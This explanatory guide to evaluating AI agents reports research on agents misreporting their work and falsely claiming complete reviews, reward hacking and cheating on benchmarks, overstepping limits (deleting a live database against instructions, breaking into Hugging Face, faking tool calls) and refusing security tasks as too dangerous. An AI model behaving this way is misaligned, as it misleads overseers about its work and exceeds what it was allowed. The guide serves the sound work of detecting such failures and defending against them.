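Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared the agents' final reports with their tool calls. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Although the files fit within the amount of text each model could process at once, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it.

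The false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but a reader of their reports would know to look further. Three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, even though OpenAI had by then trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks.

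The researchers made these jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. Yang and colleagues studied real sessions between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 work reports against the session records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

When agents made false claims, they had usually done real work. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. They found that 69% overstated what the work achieved, and only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the request they were meant to update was unchanged.

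Reports of success need more checking than reports of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In some of the false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

### How the scoring of shortcuts changes measured ability

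How an evaluator counts a shortcut can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes in half its attempts. It does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

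METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task, and in another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
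|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Removing the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the test suite had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

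The policy team has to make the same choice about the brief with the false reading claim. If the team counts that run as a failure, the success rate is 82.5% (33 of 40 runs). If it counts the run as a success, the rate is 85%. One such run makes little difference, but the choice would matter a lot if the agent took shortcuts on most of the difficult briefs. The team should decide how to count runs with shortcuts before it starts, and report them separately.

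The rate of shortcuts can change a lot between versions of an agent. On a programming benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed reward hacking on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. The rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In most cases, the agent found the official solution in the project's version history. They don't attribute the drops to better behavior, because access to that history and to the internet may have differed between the tests.

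### Which checks catch these failures

An operator who looks only at the output will miss these failures because the output satisfies the check. The operator needs information that the agent's shortcut did not affect.

One way to catch corner-cutting is to check the work against criteria the agent hasn't seen. These criteria must follow from the instructions, as in SpecBench, or the agent will fail for not guessing a secret requirement. The policy team can tell the agent that every claim needs a source that supports it, and choose which claims to trace only after the brief arrives. If the team always checks the first three references and tells the agent so, good results on those three would be weak evidence about the rest.

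The team can also require proof that the result was used and worked. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, describes a coding agent that redesigned part of his social app. The tests reported "543 passed, 0 failed" and the screenshots looked fine, but on the live site the main banner was a black rectangle and the cards did not respond to clicks. One person tapping the page would have found both problems. In 27 of the 56 notable failures he logged over two weeks, the agent claimed that something worked when it didn't. The log covers only one developer's failures, so it can't show how often the agent succeeded. For the policy team, proof of use would mean finding the new brief in the database as a colleague would, opening it and following a reference to the passage it cites.

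Finally, the operator can compare the final report with the trajectory. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same underlying model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's standard of evidence was sometimes stricter than a reasonable reviewer's.

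The trajectory should come from software the agent cannot edit. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The reviewer also has to check the outcome. In Yang and colleagues' example, that means opening the request the changes were meant to update.

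Closing one shortcut may leave another open. After Luo and colleagues blocked the agent from reading a hidden test through the version history, a second copy remained elsewhere in the system, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Replaying the old shortcut had suggested that the problem was fixed. An operator who changes the setup to stop a shortcut therefore needs fresh runs as well as a replay of the old shortcut.

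### When the instructions are at fault

Some apparent shortcuts are reasonable readings of a bad instruction. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that wrote all seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file, while the grading rubric required an existing file. They treated this as a fault in the task or its grading rather than as reward hacking. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

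Clearer rules sometimes greatly reduce cheating. In preliminary experiments, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from the prompt of another benchmark, including a ban on training with the test data. The agent then cheated in four of five runs, while they recorded no cheating in four runs with the rules in place. They think the agent took the shorter prompt as permission to do anything that raised the score. There were very few runs, and they differed in length and in the model the agent was improving.

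The policy team can judge whether its instructions were at fault by asking whether a competent new colleague, given the same instructions, would have known that the act was wrong. If the team asked for "recent sources" and the agent used some from four years ago, the team should give a date and run the task again. But saying it read a paper when it didn't is unacceptable under any interpretation of the instructions. If the agent substitutes something for what the team requested and says so, the case falls between these two, because the team can see the substitution and reject it. The team can also add a rule against such substitutions if the instructions didn't mention them.

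## How do agents get stuck, and how does it show?

Two of the seven faults in the policy team's trial were stalls at a login page. Suppose the trajectories show that the agent got stuck differently each time. In one run, it requested the same page repeatedly and got the same login form each time. In the other, it kept searching for a free copy of a report that existed only behind the login. Both runs went on until somebody stopped them.

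An agent can get stuck by repeating a failed step, switching back and forth between two approaches, or continuing after the goal is out of reach. It can also stop early and hand over a partial result. These patterns leave different traces, so a limit that catches one may miss another.

### Repeating a failed step

An agent chooses each step based on the text in its context, which is mostly its instructions and the record of earlier steps. If a failed call adds nothing new to that text, the agent may be most likely to make the same call again.

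*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments and the same result. Running a test again after an edit is not a loop if the result changes. In one example, an agent had to find unvisited servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It searched three times without marking anything, so every search returned the same server.

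Agents can also get stuck on long runs because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary, typically once the window is 90% to 95% full. The agent then no longer sees anything the summary left out, which may include the steps that failed.

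Chen and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that need many tool calls. With the full history, 29.0% of runs contained a loop. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). For 300 summarised histories, the researchers then sampled the agent's next step with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

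Missing records cause loops, but agents also repeat calls they can still see. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Similarly, the small model in the experiment by Rao and colleagues kept proposing flagged links, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction.

Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them, though hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Chen and colleagues also trained models to avoid repeats. For Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run shrank from 15 steps to about 5, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The small model was apparently looping on tasks it would have failed anyway. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

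For MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures, researchers annotated about 1,600 runs from seven systems of cooperating agents and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Step repetition was the most common, at 15.7% of failures, and failing to recognise when to stop accounted for 12.4%. This account comes from Meiklejohn's (2026) summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. The shares may differ for an agent working alone.

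Some repetition is harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents that investigate faults and found step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An operator who stopped every run at the first repeated step would end many that would have succeeded.

### Moving between two approaches

An agent may switch approaches after an error, hit a different error and return to the first approach. It responds to the latest error, and the reason it dropped the first approach may be far back in the history or missing from a summary. The policy team's agent could alternate between a publisher's page that needs a login and a library catalogue that links back to the publisher.

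Counts of this pattern are harder to find. The closest are in *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026), which saved coding agents' work after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. On tasks in nine programming languages, the model Laguna-XS.2 broke and then repaired its own fix in 31% of the runs that had reached a correct one. Some of those breaks were probably half-finished edits.

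Simple detectors can miss an agent that alternates between two actions. Chen and colleagues mention that OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. An alternating agent never takes the same action twice in a row, so a detector also needs to compare each step with all the earlier ones.

### Working on after the goal is out of reach

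Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs in which agents typed commands to complete computing tasks. The agents used seven models, mostly released in 2025. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, two people marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run had 27 steps. The deciding error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16.

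In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the folder and built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when another command reported that there was no project there. Unchecked assumptions like this one were the decisive error in 30.7% of the failed runs. Each later step makes sense if the assumption is true, so the agent has little reason to go back and check it.

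Zhao, Li and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did after the point of no return:

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
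| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The point of no return is judged in hindsight. The agent did not recover from there, though another attempt from the same point might have. Still, an operator watching an agent try to fix the wrong problem would see plenty of plausible activity.

### Stopping early

In many agent designs, a run ends when the model writes a final message instead of making another tool call, so the agent decides when the work is done. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes research agents that tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write their report after one shallow pass. In one run, an outside control program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The extra pass ruled out some alternatives but didn't change the answer, which was to keep the original baseline.

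Early stopping is easy to overlook because the agent still delivers a document and the run costs little. If the policy team's housing briefs usually cite about 15 sources and one cites 4, someone should check where the agent stopped searching.

### Failures in very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a group chat service. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each task, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

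The paper sorts 526 failures from ten of the tasks by cause. Broken or wrong code accounted for 41.6%, running out of time for 31.4%, reward hacking for 15.4%, stopping early for 7.6% and poor self-checking for 4.0%. The abstract lists early stopping among the frequent causes, but by this count it was much rarer than running out of time. The count may be low, because a run that stopped early with broken code could have been counted as broken code. One model assigned all the labels, and nobody measured whether another would agree.

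An agent building the compiler stopped early. It saw that 778 of 780 visible tests passed and declared the work final, but it failed because the task required every test to pass. Another agent, working on a tool for Java programmers, timed out after three hours and passed only 42.8% of the main checks.

Long runs also contained stretches of identical tool calls, including one of 877 in a row. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these stretches grew longer. Repetition depended heavily on the agent software. With Terminus 2, an open-source framework, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call with the same arguments, compared with 4% for Claude Code. Terminus 2 also produced 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers audited, but it ran in seven of the 13 combinations, so it would have had more than half of the timeouts even if they were spread evenly.

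Terminus 2 passed none of the 71 runs in which it summarised its history, compared with 8.9% of the runs in which it did not. Summarising may not have caused the failures, because software summarises mainly in long runs, which are often already going badly.

### Signs an operator can see

The clearest sign that an agent is stuck is a repeated call that returns the same result, which a script can count. Another is a rising cost while the work stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the last three outputs or file states, and watching for edits that get smaller until they change almost nothing. If the agent is writing a research brief, the team could count the new sources it opened and the new passages it drafted in the last ten steps. An agent that keeps opening different pages without finding anything new is also stuck.

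A rising step count can mean that an agent is repeating itself or that it is working more thoroughly, so the operator has to look at what the extra steps did. *T1* (2026) reports a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

New results are not always progress either. An article published by O'Reilly describes an agent that ran 40 machine learning experiments overnight. Each time the agent saved the file, a code-formatting tool changed one of its settings, and the agent kept producing plausible numbers for about four hours with no error or alert. The author noticed only because experiments 30 to 38 had brought no improvement. A useful measure of progress therefore has to track the goal, which for the policy team means counting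 the questions answered from sources the agent has read.

Automatic monitors catch only some of these runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues had a separate model read the opening part of each run and predict whether the run could still succeed. Even when given the task's requirements, the model caught at most 28.8% of the runs that could not.

### Limits on steps, cost and time without progress

A step limit stops any run that goes on too long, whatever the cause. A cost limit is also useful because the model usually rereads the whole history at each step, which makes cost rise faster than the number of steps. *TurnCost* (2026) estimates that cost grows with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3. Cost also varies between repeated runs of the same task, so the limit needs to be somewhat higher than the expected cost.

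A progress limit stops the agent after a set number of steps or minutes without a change in the chosen measure of progress. It catches a loop much sooner than a step limit does. In the runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, successful recoveries from an error took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. They advise capping recovery at about the typical successful length, but a cap of 5 would stop roughly half of the recoveries that would otherwise succeed, so a cap somewhat above 12 is safer.

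None of these limits catches an agent that stops early. Catching one requires a minimum, such as a list of questions that the brief must answer or mark as unanswered.

### Working out a step limit

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical hard limit. In Cim and colleagues' tests on Python tasks, successful runs ended at a median of step 48 with one model and step 95 with another. A limit of 50 would have stopped more than half of the second model's successful runs. The policy team should base its limit on its own record.

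The trial runs need a generous limit, or somebody watching who can stop them. If the software had cut every run at step 50, the record would contain no successful run longer than 50 steps, and the limit would seem about right. *TurnCost* describes a data set that has this fault because it left out every run that hit its limit. The team should count only runs that passed a full check, because a run may be short only because the agent skipped its reading.

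Suppose the 33 clean runs took at least 18 steps each, with a median of 30. The three longest took 48, 55 and 61 steps, and the rest took 44 or fewer. The two stalled runs would have continued indefinitely. The table compares three step limits on the three longest clean runs and the two stalled runs, assuming the team reruns any clean run that gets cut off.

| Step limit | Good runs cut off | Steps used by the five runs | Steps to rerun those cut off | Total |
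|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 3 | 220 | 164 | 384 |
| 61 | 0 | 286 | 0 | 286 |
| 90 | 0 | 344 | 0 | 344 |

The lowest limit is the most expensive. A limit of 61 does best on these runs but fits them too closely. If later runs resemble the trial, the next good run has a 1 in 34 chance of being longer than all 33, so about 3 in every 100 good briefs would hit the limit. A limit of 90, about 1.5 times the longest good run, uses 58 more steps on these runs and leaves room for harder topics. By *TurnCost*'s estimate, a stalled run of 90 steps would cost nearly four times as much as a median run, which is probably acceptable if only 2 runs in 40 stall. The progress limit should stop most stalled runs earlier.

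A step limit that is too tight cuts off the hardest tasks first, because they tend to take longest. In a small control on ten runs, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found two that could still have succeeded with a full step budget but ran out of steps under a shorter one. A tight limit can also cut off an agent's checking. Cim and colleagues found that successful coding agents spent a median of 35% to 60% of their steps after their first correct fix, mostly testing and checking. Some of those steps are wasted, and in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong one. But the agent can't see the official tests, so it has to do some checking to know that it has finished.

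A run that hits a limit should save its work and report what remains. The team can then extend the run, and may find that the brief was nearly done.

### Asking for help

At the login page, the agent should have asked whether the team had an account or wanted the report listed as unread. Asking would have prevented both stalls. The agent needs a way to ask, as Matter's agents needed a reporting tool, and it should continue with the rest of the brief while it waits for an answer.

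A question is useful if the agent could not have found the answer in its instructions or with its tools, and if different answers would lead to different work. An agent that asks "Should I continue?" after every source is asking a question that fails both tests. The team can log each question with its answer and note whether the answer changed what the agent did next. If a question always gets the same answer, that answer belongs in the instructions.

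Asking permission for actions that are hard to undo is an exception. Even after twenty approvals in a row, an agent should still ask before deleting a record, because the question is there for the rare case when someone refuses. The team should write down why such a question exists. In the O'Reilly article, an agent improving a set of reusable instructions removed a step that asked the user a question, because nobody had documented the step's purpose and the agent treated it as unnecessary.

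The log won't show questions that the agent should have asked but didn't. To find those, the team has to search the trajectories for stalls and guesses, and note how many steps the agent took before the point where a person would have asked.

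## How should the first runs be chosen and read?

Invented sources, cut corners and stalls show up in early runs only if the tasks can trigger them and somebody reads the runs closely. Suppose the policy team made 20 pilot runs to find out what goes wrong before making the 40 runs it used to estimate how often.

### Writing down what counts as failure

Before the pilot, the team needs a standard for the finished brief. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, two experts judging the result of a good task would independently reach the same verdict. "The brief should be well sourced" fails this test, because one reviewer may accept a news story where another expects the original report. A standard that passes is "Every link opens, and the agent opened every source it cites."

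Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a known good answer that passes every check. Someone on the team could write one brief by hand and grade it as if the agent had written it. If that brief fails, the standard needs changing. Grading errors can greatly distort scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it ran with less restrictive agent software.

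The standard should mostly cover the result, because tests that require an exact sequence of tool calls fail agents that find a valid method nobody expected. The policy team needs only a few rules about the steps, such as requiring the agent to open a source before citing it.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A team with a new agent has no record of failures, but it has past requests and knows which briefs gave its own staff trouble. The pilot might look like this:

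| Requests | Runs | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary requests from recent months | 5 | How the agent handles routine work |
| 3 hard requests, where sources disagree or sit behind logins | 3 | Stalls, substitutions and unsupported claims |
| 2 malformed requests, one with no date range and one about a report that doesn't exist | 2 | Whether the agent asks or guesses |
| 1 of the ordinary and 1 of the hard requests, four more times each | 8 | Whether the result changes when nothing else does |
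| 1 of the ordinary requests in two new wordings | 2 | Whether phrasing changes the result |

An agent should respond to a malformed request by asking about it or reporting the problem. An agent that asked about everything would do well in a pilot with only malformed requests, so the pilot also needs ordinary requests to show whether the agent asks too often. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, checking only whether the model searched when it should could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore included questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

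The 40 counted runs should use real requests from colleagues, taken as they arrive. Deliberately hard topics would overstate the failure rate on normal work, and easy ones would understate it. The team should therefore report the hard and malformed requests separately.

### Limiting what the agent can damage

During the pilot, nobody knows yet how the agent will use its permissions. The team can give it a copy of the database, an account that can't send messages, and access to only the internal systems that the briefs require.

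Each run should also start from a clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Similarly, if the policy team's agent found its own draft from an earlier run, its work on a repeat of the same request would look better than it should. Anthropic calls runs with a clean start "isolated", but a clean start does not stop an agent from reaching systems outside the test.

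### Checking that the limits hold

Instructions do not reliably limit what an agent does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Agents can also reach outside systems, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

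A configuration mistake can cause harm even when an agent is unlikely to break into anything, as with one that writes research briefs. If the agent's "copy" of the policy team's database still points to the live one, an ordinary edit will change records that other people use.

The team should therefore test the limits before the first run. Someone can use the agent's account and environment to try to edit a live record, send an email and open an internal page, all of which should fail. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, so the team also needs to look for effects outside the boundary, such as unexpected entries in the live database's change log. The team should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent's tools or accounts.

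### Reading before counting

With the limits in place, the team can run the pilot and read its outputs. Andrew Ng's letter *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* recommends looking at a handful of outputs before deciding what to measure. A program that sorts items into two classes can make only two kinds of mistake, but an agent that copies invoices into a database can get the due date, amount or currency wrong, confuse the payer's address with the biller's, or make a faulty call to another program. Nobody is likely to list all of these errors in advance. If the policy team had begun with a script that counted dead links, it would have known exactly how many there were but might never have noticed that the agent claimed to have read a paper it hadn't opened.

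*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that scored unexpectedly low on a set of 40 computer security puzzles. The score alone would have suggested that the agents lacked skill, but when the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals in other wording. They ended up with four categories: no refusal, refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and never attempting it.

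In a separate review, the AI Security Institute found that several agents often gave up on hard tasks. In about 30% of their messages, these agents suggested that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in under half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

The team should read all 20 pilot trajectories in full. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sorts the record by stage (what the agent started with, what it did and what it produced) and by source (the test, the surrounding software and the model). This helps a reader find where a fault began. For example, an agent may stall at a login page because its instructions left out the password, and a better model would not fix that.

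For the 40 counted runs, the team may not have time to read every step. Dubois and colleagues suggest combining random picks with targeted ones:

- runs that ended close to a step limit
- runs with tool errors
- successful runs that were suspiciously short, which may contain a shortcut

The team can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some. The random picks matter because the targeted ones mostly find the kinds of failure the team already suspects.

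Incomplete runs also need to stay in the record. Dubois and colleagues removed them from their example data before analysis, which may suit a study of refusals. If the policy team did the same, it would delete both of its stalled runs.

### Sorting failures into named kinds

While reading the pilot runs, the team keeps a failure log. Each entry gives the run, the step, a plain description of what happened, and what harm the fault would have done if nobody had noticed it. The entries don't need categories yet.

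*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes a way to build the categories, borrowed from qualitative research. In open coding, a reader labels episodes in the log. In axial coding, the reader looks for what the labels have in common and groups them. For example, "orients by scanning" and "maps workspace before acting" both become "initial spatial orientation". A category has to be specific enough to differ from the others and general enough to apply to more than one trajectory. The policy team could group its notes like this, and then use the same categories for the 40 counted runs:

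| Notes | Named kind | Counted runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| "Address fits the department's pattern but no search returned it"; "joined parts of two addresses" | Invented link | 4 |
| "Says it read the paper, but no step opens it" | False claim of reading | 1 |
| "Kept requesting the same login form"; "kept searching for a free copy" | Stall at a login page | 2 |
| None | Wrong database edit | 0 |
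| None | Other | 0 |

The row for wrong edits belongs in the table even though the count is zero, because it shows that the team checked for them.

### When to freeze the categories

If the team changes its categories during the count, the failure rate can change even if the agent has not. For example, if reviewers begin checking for wrong papers after run 20, the second half of the trial will look worse than the first.

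The categories are ready to freeze when a few fresh trajectories add no new kind of failure and two people sort the same failures in the same way. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reports three rounds of this work, which produced 14 categories. After each round, three experts independently labelled a random sample, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

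α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers sort ten faulty references into "invented link" and "wrong paper". They both choose "invented link" for four, both choose "wrong paper" for four and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 20%. Each label was used ten times in total, so chance alone would produce disagreement about 53% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. This is lower than their 80% agreement because, with only two labels, they would have agreed on almost half the references by chance. They should discuss the two disputed references and write down a rule that settles them.

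Ng expects teams to adjust their measures often, because agents can go wrong in so many ways. A team can keep its counts comparable by changing its list of failure categories only between batches of runs, then rereading the earlier runs using the new list. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category, with a written explanation, for failures that don't fit the list.

Once the categories are frozen, a script or another model can do some of the counting. Someone first has to compare its labels with those of a person who hasn't seen them. The comparison should include runs that the program did not flag, because only those can show what it misses. Anthropic suggests letting a model that grades runs answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

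### Repeating tasks and changing the conditions

An agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured this inconsistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent handles requests from simulated customers, such as refunds and booking changes. The researchers excluded the benchmark's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

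They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same conditions give the same result | Ran each task five times | Low for all models |
| Robustness: small changes don't break the agent | Reworded each task five times, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed data formats | Rewording hurt some models much more than others; most coped well with faults and new formats |
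| Predictability: the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 | Average confidence became more accurate, but often did not show which tasks had failed |
| Safety: failures do limited harm | Had another model look for broken rules and rate the severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

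Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### Calculating outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. For each task, p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

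The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. This variance, p(1 − p), is highest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

A task that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has p = 0.8, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. One that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in all five scores 1.

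A task that fails all five times also scores 1, so the score has to be read with the success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always succeeds on three of five tasks and always fails on the other two. It scores 1, and its operator can give those two tasks to a person. The other succeeds in three of five runs on every task. It scores 0.04, and its operator can't tell in advance which runs will fail.

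Five runs give only a rough score. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint stated this calculation incorrectly, so scores quoted from that version may be wrong.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. Agents tended to choose similar types of action across runs, but in a different order. If the policy team's hard request succeeds in four of its five runs, the team can compare the trajectories to find where the failed run diverged.

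### Rewordings, tool faults and self-rated confidence

The study's rewordings imitated how people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy from this on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording lowers accuracy less on τ-bench because a reworded request still leads to the same few possible actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else. Research briefs are closer to GAIA in this respect, so the policy team should include requests in its colleagues' own words, without tidying them first, to learn how the agent handles them.

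The good results on tool faults are weaker evidence. The researchers injected timeouts, server errors and incomplete responses, but the code outline in their appendix retries a failed call up to three times before returning the fault. If the experiment worked that way, only about 1 in 10 injected faults would have reached the agent, affecting about 2% of its calls. They also warn that their tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

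Confidence ratings can be accurate on average without being useful for individual tasks. Suppose the policy team's agent rates its confidence at 85 for every brief. Since 82.5% of the runs were clean, the rating is well calibrated, but it doesn't help find the seven faulty runs. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often a successful task had a higher rating than a failed one, across all such pairs. Uninformative ratings would score about 50%.

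Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-rated tasks worked no better than chance for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The policy team should therefore use the agent's ratings to decide which briefs to skip checking only if its own records show that the ratings work. With only seven faulty runs, those records could provide only rough evidence.

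Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one set of agent software. A model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. Other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. The study set the temperature, which controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words, to zero where the models allowed it. Agents used in practice may run at a higher temperature and be less reliable than the study found.

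### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes all three attempts about 42% of the time (0.75³). It passes at least one of the three about 98% of the time.

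Pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. The policy team could have the agent write each brief three times, but the team would then have to check up to three to find a good one. If the briefs go out unchecked, pass^k is more relevant, because every failure reaches a reader.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured both on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran each agent ten times on every task and calculated the results for groups of five attempts. For a task solved in 8 of the 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so its pass^5 is 22%. The table gives the measured averages for two agents. The last two columns give the results the formulas above would produce if every task were equally hard.

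| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) | pass@5 if tasks were equally hard | pass^5 if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

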